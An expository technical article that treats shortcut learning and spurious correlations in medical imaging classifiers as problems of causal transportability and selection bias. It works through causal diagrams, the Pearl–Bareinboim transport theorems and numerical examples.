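# Diagnosing spurious feature reliance as a failure of transport: shortcuts, confounding, selection bias and distribution shift in medical imaging and remote sensing

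## Classifiers, causal diagrams and the words in dispute

A prediction model relies on a spurious feature when it bases its output on something that accompanies the right answer in the training data but need not accompany it elsewhere. This problem occurs across machine learning and matters a good deal in medical imaging and remote sensing, where developers often train a model in one place and use it in another. Papers describe it under several names, including shortcut learning, spurious correlation, confounding and distribution shift. In causal inference, the study of how to draw conclusions about causes from data, transport is the related problem of whether a result learned in one population, the source, holds in another, the target. Treating spurious feature reliance as a failure of transport means asking in each case what differed between source and target, and whether data from the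 source could ever have been enough.

*A structural characterization of shortcut features for prediction* (Bellamy, Hernán and Beam, 2022) gives the example of a developer who trains a model to recognise COVID-19 on chest X-rays from four hospitals, hoping that it will pick up signs of disease such as lung opacity. Some of the hospitals treat more COVID-19 patients than others, and each hospital's X-rays have a different watermark in the top-right corner. Because the watermark predicts the diagnosis, the model may learn to use it, as models trained on real COVID-19 datasets have done. What it learned about watermarks won't help it recognise COVID-19 at a fifth hospital that uses a different watermark or none.

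### What a classifier estimates

The model in this example is a classifier that takes an image X and estimates P(Y∣X), the probability of each value of the label Y (here, infected or not) among cases with that image. X includes the watermark as well as the lungs. If films with a certain watermark come more often from infected patients, the correct value of P(Y∣X) in the training population depends on the watermark, and a model that ignored it would generally do a little worse there.

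Developers usually check a classifier on a test set of images held back from the training pool. *A Brief Introduction to Causal Inference in Machine Learning* (Cho, 2024) explains the assumption behind this check. Let p* be the distribution behind the training data and q* the distribution of the data the model is used on. The test score estimates the error under p*, and it estimates the error under q* only if the two distributions are equal. Cho also gives a short proof that, without some assumption relating the two, learning p* doesn't guarantee any improvement under q*. Suppose a task has two labels, and the target has the same images but reversed label probabilities, so that q*(y∣x) = 1 − p*(y∣x). Anything that brings the model closer to p* then takes it further from q*, and the model can avoid getting worse on the target only by learning nothing. Nobody expects a complete reversal like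 this at a new hospital, but even a high test score can't rule it out.

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) make the same point in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* with a toy network that sorts pictures of stars and moons. In training, the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. A network could solve this task by shape, by position, or by counting white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Testing it on new pictures with the same layout would not reveal which rule it had learned. When the researchers changed the layout, the network did no better than random guessing, because it had learned position.

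Accuracy can also fall when a model has not learned a shortcut. Suppose a lung finding appears in 80% of infected patients and 10% of everyone else, at every hospital. By Bayes' rule, a patient with the finding has an 89% probability of being infected if half of all patients are infected, but only 30% if one in twenty is. Cho gives the example of a COVID-19 model trained in the winter of 2021, when the disease was widespread, and used in the winter of 2024, when it was much rarer. The model would overestimate the risk even though it relies on a sound feature rather than an artefact, because the P(Y∣X) it learned in 2021 is wrong for 2024.

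### Reading a causal diagram

We can't say which targets are possible without describing how the data came about. A causal diagram describes this by drawing variables as nodes and direct causes as arrows, with no loops. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2020) defines an arrow A → B to mean that forcing A to take different values would change the likelihood of B, all else held constant.

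Sunlight damages skin cells, and the damage can lead to skin cancer, so the arrows run sunlight → damage → cancer. Sunlight also affects vitamin D levels, so vitamin D and cell damage are associated even though neither affects the other. The association disappears among people with equal exposure to the sun. An association that comes from a common cause is called confounding, and the common cause, here sunlight, is called the confounder.

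Genetic predisposition also contributes to cell damage. Two arrows now meet at "damage", which makes it a collider, a common effect of two variables. Colliders behave the opposite way from common causes. Sunlight and genes are independent in the population at large but become associated among people with damaged skin, where someone who has seen little sun is more likely to have the genes. The same thing can happen in an archive of scans. Suppose that half of 100 scans come from sick patients and half are blurred, with no connection between the two, so that each of the four combinations has 25 scans. The archive discards the 25 blurred scans from healthy patients and keeps the rest. Every blurred scan left then comes from a sick patient, compared with half of the sharp ones, so blur predicts disease in the archive solely because of how the scans were selected.

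A path is any chain of arrows between two variables, whichever way the arrows point. Conditioning on a variable means looking only at cases with a given value of it, either by choice or because the dataset contains no others. A path is open, meaning that it can carry a statistical association, when the analyst has conditioned on every collider along it (or on an effect of that collider) and on no other node on the path. Otherwise it is closed. In the X-ray example, the path infection → admitting hospital → watermark is open across the four hospitals, but looking at only one hospital closes it.

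All of this concerns what an observer sees. Intervening is another matter, and causal inference marks it with the do-operator. P(v∣u) is the probability of v among cases where u happens to take some value. P(v∣do(u)) is the probability of v after someone has set u to that value by force, which removes every arrow into u. If u and v share a common cause w, Cho's formulas for the two come to this:

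P(v∣u) = Σ_w P(w∣u) P(v∣u, w)

P(v∣do(u)) = Σ_w P(w) P(v∣u, w)

Observing u gives evidence about w, but setting u does not, because w did not influence the value that was set. Vitamin D levels predict skin damage, but taking supplements would not change the damage. Likewise, adding a busy hospital's watermark to a film would not infect the patient.

A good classifier need not use only features that cause the disease. Lung opacity is an effect of the disease, as is the watermark (by way of the admitting hospital), and changing either one on the film does not change whether the patient has the disease. The do-operator therefore cannot distinguish the feature that radiologists want a classifier to use from the one they don't. The two features differ in whether the causal path from the disease to the feature stays the same at another hospital.

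### One problem, several vocabularies

"Shortcut" has the most settled meaning of the disputed words. Geirhos and colleagues apply it to "decision rules that perform well on standard benchmarks but fail to transfer" to harder conditions. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) defines it almost identically, as "spurious rules that hold within training distributions but fail to generalize". Both definitions treat a shortcut as a rule the model follows, whereas Bellamy and colleagues use the word for the feature itself. The two uses need separate names. A shortcut feature is one whose link to the label holds in the training setting but not in every setting where the model is meant to work. Shortcut learning is a trained model's reliance on such a feature. A model may not rely on a shortcut feature, such as a watermark, even if it is common in the training data.

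"Spurious correlation" is a much looser term. Statisticians use it for a correlation that is not causal. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, reviewed 287 papers to see what machine-learning researchers mean by it, and could count a paper under more than one meaning. In 44% of the papers it meant a correlation that does not generalise; in 36%, one that is irrelevant to the task; in 28%, one that is harmful; and in 18%, one that a human would not use. Only 12 papers (4%) invoked causation. Bell and Wang point out that all four meanings fit a well-known pneumonia model that had learned to detect a metal token technicians lay on the patient, though each suggests a different remedy. They also found that researchers who appeal to generalisation rarely say to which distributions. For transport, this is the survey's most damaging result, because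 the claim that a correlation does not generalise has no definite meaning without a target distribution.

A correlation can be spurious in the statistical sense without being spurious in the "does not generalise" sense. In Bell and Wang's example, the tide correlates with brightness at night because the moon's phase drives both. A statistician calls that correlation spurious, even though it will still hold next month. Cho describes a convention that calls any correlation causal if it holds in both training and testing, under which moonlight would count as a cause of the tides.

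Clever Hans was a horse that appeared to understand human language but was actually watching his questioners' faces. In *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, Steinmann and colleagues (2024) conclude that "Clever Hans behaviour" in a model is another name for shortcut learning. They define a correlation as spurious if the input feature is not relevant to solving the task as intended. They divide such correlations into world-induced ones, such as the water behind most photographs of waterbirds, and sampling-induced ones, such as a photographer's signature that happens to appear only on the waterbird pictures.

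They also object to the use of "confounder" in many machine-learning papers to mean simply the shortcut feature. In their bird example, suppose that a bird's characteristics determine both where it lives and whether it counts as a waterbird. The characteristics are then the common cause, and therefore the confounder in the causal sense, while the background is the shortcut feature. An instruction to "remove the confounder" from this dataset could therefore mean removing either the background or the characteristics that the model should use.

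*Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (Müller and Berens, 2026) still uses these terms loosely. It describes shortcut learning as the exploitation of "spurious correlations or confounding factors". In its causal graph, a confounder affects two labels, but in its experiments the second label, patient sex, is itself the confounder in a model that detects fluid around the lungs. When the correlation between the two labels reverses in the test data, the paper's figure marks the change as a distribution shift. This does not invalidate the benchmark, but readers cannot tell from the terms alone which variable causes which.

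"Distribution shift" means any difference between the training distribution and the distribution in use. The standard subdivisions go by which part of the distribution moves:

- Covariate shift: P(X) changes and P(Y∣X) stays.
- Label shift: P(Y) changes and P(X∣Y) stays.
- Concept shift: P(Y∣X) changes.

Even these terms overlap. In the calculation above, only the prevalence changed, which is label shift. But that change moved P(Y∣X) from 89% to 30%, which looks like concept shift if you examine only that quantity. Geirhos and colleagues blur the terms further by listing learning under covariate shift, anticausal learning, dataset bias and the Clever Hans effect as names under which researchers have studied shortcut learning.

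*An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures* (2026), on detectors of faked speech, distinguishes domain shift, which degrades almost any model, from shortcut learning, a selective failure of models that relied on a regularity of the training set. The distinction is useful, but one failure can involve both, because shift is a difference between two populations and shortcut learning is a property of a model. A shortcut fails when its correlation with the label disappears, which is itself a change in distribution. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) sorts shortcuts in text classification by the causal process that creates them, with separate classes for features that the label generates and for correlations that arise because only selected examples enter the training set.

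### Two exact definitions

According to *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026), the field "still lacks a unified, formal definition of shortcut features". Two attempts at a definition are close enough to transport to be worth comparing.

Bellamy and colleagues sort features by the paths that join them to the label. A non-shortcut feature, such as lung opacity, connects to the label only through open paths that are conserved between training and deployment. A shortcut feature, such as the watermark, has at least one open path that is not conserved. An irrelevant feature, such as the number of ribs, has no open path to the label in the training data. The path that is not conserved can take several forms: the label may cause the feature, the two may share a common cause that operates only in the training setting, or the feature may cause the label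 in training but not in deployment. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning* cites Bellamy and colleagues for the view that a shortcut is a feature with a non-causal correlation to the label. This is a misreading, because on their account a cause of the label can be a shortcut feature and an effect of the label can be a good predictor.

The other definition does not use graphs. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka, 2026) splits a model's input z into a core part and a spurious part. It requires that, given the core part, the spurious part and the target y be dependent in training and independent in deployment. The spurious part therefore adds information about y only in training. Shortcut learning means that the predictor relies on the spurious part.

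Their experiment shows the idea in unusually clean conditions. The models use numerical features of a mathematical problem to predict which of two optimisation algorithms will do better on it. Both algorithms use only the order of the values they compute, so stretching the values without reordering them doesn't change what the algorithms do. It does change many of the features. A model with access to all the features scored an R² of 0.85 on the original problems (1 would be perfect prediction) and 0.23 on the stretched ones. A model restricted to features that stretching doesn't change scored 0.45 on both. Since the correct answers stayed the same, only reliance on the other features can explain the drop. This is harder to isolate at a new hospital, where patients, scanners and habits all change at once.

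The definitions disagree about some cases. Suppose a watermark predicts infection but adds nothing once the model has seen the lungs. Bellamy and colleagues still count it as a shortcut feature because its path breaks at the next hospital, but it fails Tanaka and colleagues' first condition. Tanaka and colleagues' definition would also usually exclude a watermark whose association with the disease only weakened or reversed at the new hospital, because it would still carry some information there. The path-based definition could cover this second watermark, but only loosely, since Bellamy and colleagues concede that they give no quantitative meaning to "conserved". The conditional-independence version also does not require the core part to predict equally well in both settings. Both definitions therefore exclude plain changes of prevalence from the class of shortcuts, which seems right, though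 it means that a model free of shortcuts can still fail to transport.

Bellamy and colleagues hold that only causal knowledge can distinguish shortcut features from other features. This is correct when the only data come from the training hospitals, since both kinds of feature improve the fit. The claim is too strong once labelled cases from the target are available, because developers can then test for conditional independence. Expert knowledge also has limits. Developers can crop out a watermark, but Bellamy and colleagues also mention that scanner makers encode X-rays in slightly different ways, which leaves a signature invisible to the human eye.

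The two agree that "shortcut" is a relation between a feature and a stated target, as Bellamy and colleagues say explicitly. The watermark is therefore a legitimate predictor for a model that will be used only at the original four hospitals, with their present patients and watermarks.

### Shifts and selection in medical images

If the verdict depends on the target, one needs a way to record how the target differs from the source. Castro and colleagues do this by adding a domain node D to the causal diagram, with an arrow into each variable whose mechanism may differ between the two. Theorems by Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim use the resulting selection diagram to determine when results from the source also hold in the target. The diagram records assumptions about what may change, and "shortcut" is a verdict on one feature that follows from those assumptions. The two ideas are therefore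 related at most, although *Scoping review of methodology for aiding generalisability and transportability* calls the shortcut predictor of Bellamy and colleagues "essentially the same idea as the selection diagram".

Castro and colleagues first determine the direction of the prediction by asking whether editing the image before it was labelled could have changed the label. Editing a scan would change the tumour outline a radiologist draws on it, so the image causes the label and the prediction is causal. A biopsy result would stay the same, so the disease causes the image, and predicting the disease is anticausal because it goes from effect to cause. Labels taken from radiology reports can fall between the two, since the radiologist may have seen blood tests as well as the image.

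They then add a variable Z for the patient's true anatomy, which the image X measures imperfectly, and obtain five kinds of shift.

| Name | Rough equivalent in machine learning | Direction | What differs | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population shift | Covariate shift | Causal | P(Z) | Age, sex, diet, genetics |
| Annotation shift | Concept shift | Causal | P(Y∣X) | Labelling policy, annotator's experience |
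| Prevalence shift | Label (target) shift | Anticausal | P(Y) | Baseline prevalence, case–control balance |
| Manifestation shift | Conditional shift | Anticausal | P(Z∣Y) | How the disease shows in the anatomy |
| Acquisition shift | Domain shift | Either | P(X∣Z) | Scanner, resolution, contrast, protocol |

Distinguishing these types of shift is useful because their remedies differ. Under population shift, the predictor is directly transportable (valid in the target with no adjustment) if the model is flexible enough and the training data cover the kinds of patient it will meet. Prevalence shift calls for reweighting the training cases by the ratio of the new class frequencies to the old. For acquisition shift, the images can be harmonised. Annotation and manifestation shift have no general remedy without strong assumptions about what changed.

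The watermark does not fit any row neatly. In the anticausal rows, the image carries information about the disease only through the anatomy, but the watermark comes from the admitting hospital. Moving the model to a hospital with a different watermark and caseload combines acquisition shift with prevalence shift, but the model had already learned to rely on the watermark from a training set that pooled hospitals differing in both. Castro and colleagues describe this danger in their prostate cancer example, where a change of scanner coincides with a change in the patients' ages. Together, the two shifts can produce confounding, and a model may then learn to predict cancer from image quality.

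Everything in the table has a cause outside the dataset, such as a different cohort or a different machine. Castro and colleagues set sample selection apart from it. There the source and target populations are the same, and the trouble is which cases entered the data. A sample-selection node S receives arrows from whatever decides entry, and the developer sees only cases with S = 1:

P_train(X, Y) = P(X, Y∣S = 1), while P_target(X, Y) = P(X, Y).

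Steinmann and colleagues trace all sampling-induced correlations back to selection bias, but the diagrams separate three kinds of selection with different effects. If entry into the dataset depends on the image alone, as when doctors send only suspicious-looking moles for biopsy, P(Y∣X) is the same in the sample as in the population, although the sample is unrepresentative in other ways. If entry depends on the label alone, one can treat the result as prevalence shift. The data may look identical to data from a population with a different prevalence, so telling the two apart requires knowing how the dataset was collected. If entry depends on both, S is a collider, and including only selected cases creates a link between disease and image that the population lacks, as with the blur in the archive. Removing that link generally requires measuring further variables that close the path, and collecting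 more cases under the same rule does not remove it.

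## The formal tests for transport and for selection bias

In a causal diagram, arrows leave a domain node D and enter a sample-selection node S. Each kind of node has its own theorem. *Causal Inference and Data Fusion in Econometrics* (2019), a survey that covers both, notes that the theorems are similar, since in both cases the analyst checks whether every path between the node and the outcome is closed. If the check fails, the analyst's options are quite different in the two cases.

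### Same data, different transport formulas

*Transportability of Causal and Statistical Relations* (Pearl and Bareinboim, 2011) begins with a randomised trial in Los Angeles that estimates the effect of a treatment X on an outcome Y in every age group Z. Researchers want to know the effect in New York City, where people are older and nobody has run a trial. P denotes probabilities in Los Angeles, and P* those in New York. For illustration, suppose that 60% of younger patients and 30% of older ones recover when treated in Los Angeles, and that older people make up 30% of the population there and 60% in New York. The recovery rate under treatment in Los Angeles is then 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 30% = 51%. If each age group has the same recovery rate under treatment in both cities, the overall rate in New York is 0.4 × 60% + 0.6 × 30% = 42%.

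The same figures could arise if Z were language skill instead of age, with "highly skilled" in place of "older", and nobody had recorded age. Older people tend to have better language skills, so skill predicts recovery even though it affects neither the treatment nor the outcome. If New Yorkers are the same age as Angelenos but acquire their skills earlier in life, the right answer for New York is 51%, and reweighting to 42% introduces an error. If New Yorkers are more skilled because they are older, 51% is wrong, and 42% may be wrong too, because the response depends on age and a highly skilled New Yorker may belong to a different age group from an equally skilled Angeleno.

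The recorded data are the same in all these stories, so no statistical analysis of the data could show which answer is right. Pearl and Bareinboim conclude that transportability is "a causal, not statistical notion".

A selection diagram records which story the analyst believes. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, define it using structural causal models, in which each variable is a function of its direct causes and a background factor. Source and target have one such model each, and the two models share a causal diagram. The analyst draws an arrow from a domain node to a variable whenever its function, or the distribution of its background factor, might differ between the two populations. (Pearl and Bareinboim write these nodes as S and call them selection variables, although they have nothing to do with how anyone sampled the data.)

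Leaving out a domain node is a strong assumption, because it means that the variable has the same mechanism in both populations. An analyst who adds a domain node to every variable assumes that the populations share no mechanisms, so no result carries over. Pearl and Bareinboim admit that deciding where domain nodes belong takes more knowledge than drawing a causal diagram for one population. *Generalised Transportability via Causal Abstractions* (2026) lists the standard setting's assumptions: both populations have the same variables and the same graph, and the mechanisms that shift are known.

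A causal effect is transportable if experimental and observational data from the source, together with observational data from the target, determine a single value for the effect in the target across all pairs of source and target models that fit the selection diagram. To prove that an effect is not transportable, one therefore constructs two such pairs that match on all of these data but give different values for the effect in the target.

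### Admissible sets

The usual way to establish transportability is to find a set of variables Z that makes the domain irrelevant to the outcome. Pearl and Bareinboim call Z S-admissible if

(Y ⊥ D ∣ Z, X) in the diagram with all arrows into X deleted.

The symbol ⊥ means that every path between the two is closed, and deleting the arrows into X represents randomising the treatment. Once someone has set X and we know Z, learning which city a patient lives in tells us nothing more about Y. If Z is S-admissible and consists of variables measured before treatment, the effect in the target is

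P*(y∣do(x)) = Σ_z P(y∣do(x), z) P*(z).

The target effect, split by z, is Σ_z P*(y∣do(x), z) P*(z∣do(x)). Because Z is admissible, we can replace the first factor with its value from Los Angeles. Treatment cannot change a patient's age, so the second factor is P*(z), which we can get from a census. If Z is instead a variable that treatment changes, such as a surrogate outcome, the weights are no longer P*(z).

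The diagrams show why age and language skill need different formulas. When Z is age, the domain node D points to Z, and conditioning on Z closes the path D → Z → Y. When Z is language skill and the age distribution is the same in both domains, the path is D → Z ← age → Y. Z is a collider on this path, so the path is closed unless we condition on Z, which makes the empty set admissible but rules out Z.

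An effect is directly transportable if it has the same value in both populations, like the 51% in the language example. The test is whether the empty set is admissible. Differences in who chooses to take a treatment always pass this test, because randomisation removes them. An effect is trivially transportable if one can compute it from the target's own observational data and the diagram, without the trial. In the diagram X → Y ← D, for example, nothing confounds X and Y, so P*(y∣do(x)) equals P*(y∣x). If X and Y also have a hidden common cause, the effect is not transportable at all, because the trial measured a mechanism that differs in the target population and the target's data are confounded. Pearl and Bareinboim identify this as the smallest graph in which transport fails.

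Finding an admissible set is sufficient for transport but not necessary. *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (Bareinboim and Pearl, 2013) gives a complete procedure, which returns a transport formula whenever one exists. When the procedure fails, no other method can succeed without further assumptions, such as a linear relationship between the variables.

### A classifier is not a causal effect

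All of these results concern P(y∣do(x)), whereas a classifier estimates P(y∣x). The difference matters in anticausal prediction. For example, editing a chest X-ray does not change whether the patient is infected, so P(y∣do(x)) equals P(y) for every image x. Transporting this causal effect perfectly would therefore give the prevalence of the disease, but no information about how to diagnose it from an X-ray.

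Pearl and Bareinboim dealt with this briefly in their 2011 paper by defining a second notion, observational transportability. Let V* be the variables to be measured in the target. A statistical relation, such as P(y∣x), is observationally transportable over V* if its target value can be computed from the full source distribution P, the target distribution P*(V*) of those variables alone, and the two causal diagrams. The aim also changes to finding how much labelling a hospital can avoid, since it could always learn P*(y∣x) by labelling enough of its own images.

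In their example, with the letters changed to match a label y and a feature x, there are two further variables, z₁ and z₂, and the only mechanism that differs between the domains is the one that produces z₁ from z₂. The target distribution then factorises as

P*(x, y, z₁, z₂) = P(x∣y, z₂) P(y∣z₁) P(z₂) P*(z₁∣z₂).

Every factor except the last comes from the source, so developers could rebuild the classifier by measuring z₁ and z₂ in the target, without new labels or new measurements of the feature.

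Even a purely statistical task can need a causal diagram, because different changes can produce the same unlabelled data. Suppose that half of the source patients are sick, and that opacity appears on the films of 80% of the sick and 20% of the healthy, so half of all films show it. In the target, where the films are unlabelled, 62% show opacity. One explanation is that 70% of the target's patients are sick, since 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 20% = 62%. In that case, 90% of patients with opacity are sick. Another is that half are sick, as before, but a different scanner produces apparent opacity in 44% of healthy patients, so only 65% of patients with opacity are sick. Castro and colleagues list these changes separately, as prevalence shift and acquisition shift, but nobody could tell from the unlabelled films which had occurred. In a causal diagram, the domain node points to the disease for prevalence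 shift and to the image for acquisition shift.

Pearl and Bareinboim make this point in general terms. Probabilities describe the combined outcome of all the mechanisms, so a change in one mechanism can spread through the whole distribution and look like a change in another. Two populations can even have the same distribution but different mechanisms. Pearl and Bareinboim contrast their approach with domain adaptation, the branch of machine learning that adjusts models to new data, in which the developer has to learn how the domains differ from the data.

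The 2011 paper left open how to decide observational transportability in general. Correa and Bareinboim (2019), in *From Statistical Transportability to Estimating the Effect of Stochastic Interventions*, gave the first procedure that is both sound and complete, including for diagrams with hidden common causes. Their opening example is a company that wants to predict sales Y from the type of advertisement shown X, in a new country. Age W influences both. The prediction in the new country is

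P*(y∣x) = Σ_w P*(y∣x, w) P*(w∣x), where P*(w∣x) is proportional to P*(x∣w) P*(w).

If only the age distribution differs, the company needs census figures for P*(w) and can take everything else from its existing records. If only the way it chooses advertisements differs, it needs P*(x∣w). If buying behaviour differs, it has to estimate P*(y∣x) entirely from new data.

The weights here are P*(w∣x), whereas the formula for causal effects uses P*(z). A change in how people come to have a given value of X does not alter a causal effect, because randomisation removes it, but it can make a prediction less accurate. Correa and Bareinboim also show that developers may have to measure a variable in the target that the classifier does not use, if that variable affects the label and its distribution has changed.

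When the common cause is hidden and its distribution changes, an exact transport formula may not exist. *Abduction-Deduction Entanglement* (2026) uses several source domains that differ in this way to construct a family of plausible targets, then trains a predictor to perform as well as possible on the worst of them. This is a weaker aim than transport, but it may be the realistic one for a model whose future users are unknown.

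### Stable predictors

Developers often know nothing definite about the hospitals that will use their model and cannot collect data there. Subbaswamy, Schulam and Saria (2019), in *Preventing Failures Due to Dataset Shift*, therefore look for predictors that need no adjustment. They call a predictor stable if it is independent of every domain node, and describe this as the predictive counterpart of direct transportability. One way to find a stable predictor is to select a subset of features Z for which (Y ⊥ D ∣ Z) holds, so that P(y∣z) is the same in every domain.

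Their example is a model that diagnoses lung cancer from chest pain and aspirin use. Cancer causes chest pain and aspirin relieves it. Smoking, which the data do not record, raises the risk of both lung cancer and heart disease, and doctors prescribe aspirin to smokers as a result. Prescribing habits differ between hospitals, so a domain node points to aspirin:

cancer ← smoking → aspirin ← D

Aspirin is a collider on this path, so using it as a feature opens the path. Using chest pain also opens it, because chest pain is partly an effect of aspirin. The only stable subset of features is the empty one, and a model with no features gives every patient the same estimate.

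Subbaswamy and colleagues avoid this by predicting from an interventional distribution, a method they call graph surgery. They treat aspirin as if someone had assigned it, which deletes the arrows into it:

P(cancer∣pain, do(aspirin)) ∝ P(cancer) P(pain∣cancer, aspirin).

The model still uses aspirin to interpret the pain, since mild pain in someone on aspirin may be worse than it seems. It no longer uses aspirin as a sign that the patient smokes, an association that depends on local habits. The do-operator is useful for prediction here even though nobody proposes an intervention.

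Graph surgery provably yields a stable predictor in every problem where feature selection does, and in some where it doesn't. For example, when a domain node points to the label because prevalence varies across domains, no subset of features gives a stable predictor. Graph surgery can still use how likely the symptoms are with and without the disease, but it ignores the base rate.

In simulations of the aspirin example, ordinary regression beat the stable methods in settings close to the training ones, but its error grew quickly as the prescribing mechanism moved away from them, while the error of the stable methods did not grow. A test on real bicycle-rental records gave weaker support for stable methods. The researchers guessed the causal diagram, trained on some seasons and predicted others. Graph surgery had the lowest error in three of eight cases, and anchor regression, which assumes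 shifts of limited size, was best or tied for best in the other five. Guaranteed stability is most useful when the target may differ greatly from the training data, and the seasons perhaps did not differ enough.

### Recovering a population from a selected sample

Pearl and Bareinboim's theory of transport excludes sampling and covers only differences that arise in nature. With a domain node, one can collect at least some data from both domains. Sample selection is more limiting because every record in the dataset has S = 1, so there are no records with S = 0 for comparison.

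Bareinboim, Tian and Pearl (2014), in *Recovering from Selection Bias in Causal and Statistical Inference*, ask when one can compute P(y∣x) for the whole population from P(x, y∣S = 1) alone. They answer with a single test:

P(y∣x) is recoverable if and only if (S ⊥ Y ∣ X) in the causal diagram.

If S and Y are independent given X, then P(y∣x) = P(y∣x, S = 1), which can be estimated directly from the data. The theorem's other half is less obvious. When a diagram fails this independence test, no calculation can recover P(y∣x) from the data, because for every such diagram there are two populations that would yield exactly the same dataset but have different values of P(y∣x).

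Lemma 1 in the paper proves this for the simplest failure, where the outcome determines selection (Y → S), as in a case-control study. Suppose that 75% of the patients in an archive are sick, whatever the value of X. This could happen because half of all patients are sick and the archive includes 90% of the sick and 30% of the healthy, or because 75% of all patients are sick and the archive includes everyone at the same rate. Both populations produce the same distribution of records, so collecting more records can't distinguish them.

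Bareinboim and colleagues note that the odds ratio is still recoverable after selection on the outcome. This ratio is the odds of disease among people with a feature divided by the odds among people without it. *Controlling Selection Bias in Causal Inference* (Bareinboim and Pearl, 2012) had already shown exactly when it can be recovered. If entry into the dataset depends on the label alone, selection multiplies every patient's odds of disease by the same factor. A classifier can then still rank patients correctly by risk, but its probabilities are wrong.

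Recovery can fail even when entry does not depend on the disease. Suppose that new and old scanners each produce half of all films, and that half of the patients on each are sick. Films from both types show a cloudy patch in 80% of sick patients, but in healthy patients the patch appears on 20% of films from new scanners and 60% from old ones. An archive takes nine films from new scanners for every one from old scanners. In the archive, 77% of cloudy films come from sick patients, compared with 67% in the population. This happens because a classifier conditions on the image, which is a collider, and so opens the path disease → image ← scanner → S.

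The repair is to bring in outside data. If there are further variables C that close the remaining paths, so that (S ⊥ Y ∣ C, X), and if someone has measured C together with X in the whole population, then

P(y∣x) = Σ_c P(y∣x, c, S = 1) P(c∣x).

In the scanner example, C is the type of scanner. In the archive, a cloudy film indicates disease in 80% of cases on new scanners and 57% on old ones. Among all cloudy films in the population, 42% come from new scanners and 58% from old ones. Weighting the two rates by these shares gives 67%, the correct figure. This requires counting unlabelled films by scanner type, but no further diagnoses. The archive must still contain some films from old scanners, because otherwise there is no old-scanner rate to weight.

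Another repair works when entry depends on the label and someone knows the true prevalence P(y). The distribution of images among the sick, P(x∣y), is then the same in the archive as in the population, and Bayes' rule does the rest:

P(y∣x) = P(x∣y) P(y) / Σ_y′ P(x∣y′) P(y′).

Other methods add assumptions instead of data. Bareinboim and colleagues cite economist James Heckman's two-step correction, which assumes linear relationships and normally distributed errors. *Towards a holistic understanding of Selection Bias for Causal Effect Identification* (2026) handles selection on the outcome by restricting the family of distributions the data may come from. *Regression-Based Estimation of Causal Effects in the Presence of Selection Bias* (2025) reviews a case in which P(y∣x) becomes recoverable once analysts observe extra variables, which it calls privileged information. These results don't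 contradict the theorem, because it covers only what follows from the diagram and the selected data.

### One training table, three structures

We can apply both tests to an invented training set of 1,000 patients, half of whom have a disease Y. An opacity F appears in 80% of the sick patients and 20% of the healthy ones. A mark M appears in the corner of the film for 90% of the sick patients and 10% of the healthy ones. Among patients with the same diagnosis, the opacity and the mark are unrelated.

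| | Opacity and mark | Opacity only | Mark only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sick | 360 | 40 | 90 | 10 |
| Healthy | 10 | 90 | 40 | 360 |

The most accurate classifier for this table uses only the mark, because most patients with a mark are sick and most without one are healthy, whether or not the image shows opacity. It is correct for 900 patients (90%), while a classifier that uses only opacity is correct for 800 (80%). Where the mark carries no information and half of patients are sick, the first classifier's accuracy falls to 50% and the second's stays at 80%.

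At least three causal structures produce exactly this table. In all three, the disease causes the opacity.

**Common cause.** Two hospitals see 500 patients each. One serves a district with an outbreak, so 450 of its patients are sick, and it prints the mark on all its films. The other has 50 sick patients and prints no mark. The hospital, which here stands for the district it serves, is a common cause of the disease and the mark (Y ← hospital → M).

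Suppose the mark is independent of the disease among 2,000 patients, with 500 in each combination. An archive keeps 90% of the patients whose mark and diagnosis agree (marked and sick, or unmarked and healthy) and 10% of the rest. The archive then holds 450 marked and 50 unmarked sick patients, and 50 marked and 450 unmarked healthy ones. Selection into the archive (S) is a collider because it depends on both the disease (Y) and the mark (M), written Y → S ← M.

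In this example, the mark is an effect of the disease (Y → M). Half of 1,000 patients are sick. Staff who already suspect the diagnosis mark the films of 450 sick patients and, by mistake, 50 healthy ones.

Bareinboim and colleagues observe that people call the results of both confounding and selection "spurious correlation", even though the two arise in fundamentally different ways. The effect structure involves neither, and the mark is still a doubtful thing to rely on. The three structures differ in where a classifier that follows the mark will fail:

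| Structure | All patients at the source, nothing changed | Prevalence falls to 20% at every hospital | Staff assign marks at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common cause | 90% | 50% | 50% |
| Selection | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Effect | 90% | 90% | 50% |
| Opacity alone, any structure | 80% | 80% | 80% |

Under selection, the classifier fails on the same population that supplied the archive, without any new hospital, scanner or patient group. It would still score 90% on a test set held back from the archive. The diagram has no domain node, and P(y∣f, m) is not recoverable because Y has an arrow into S.

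If the mark and the disease share a common cause, the classifier works as long as the two hospitals' caseloads and marks stay the same. When the outbreak ends, a domain node points to the disease and the mark loses its predictive value. The hospitals could then rebuild P*(y∣f, m) by counting sick and healthy patients at each site, because the relation between disease and opacity has not changed. If the mark is an effect of the disease, the end of the outbreak does not affect the classifier's accuracy, since staff still mark 90% of the sick and 10% of the healthy. Moving to a hospital with different marking habits would affect it. The domain node then points to M, and opacity alone is a stable predictor.

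The bottom row of the table makes opacity look more reliable than it is. Opacity is 80% accurate at any prevalence only because it is right equally often about the sick and the healthy. The probability that a patient with opacity is sick still changes with prevalence. When prevalence falls to 20%, it drops from 80% to 50%.

In the selection structure, 80% of patients with opacity are sick in both the archive and the population, but P(y∣f) matches only because the archive happens to keep half of the sick and half of the healthy. The diagram does not guarantee this match, because conditioning on opacity leaves the arrow from Y to S open. If the mark instead appeared on one patient in twenty, with the same rule for entry, the archive would keep 14% of the sick and 86% of the healthy, and only 39% of its patients with opacity would be sick. A classifier trained there on opacity alone would label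 every patient healthy, which would be correct for 86% of the archive's test set and 50% of the population.

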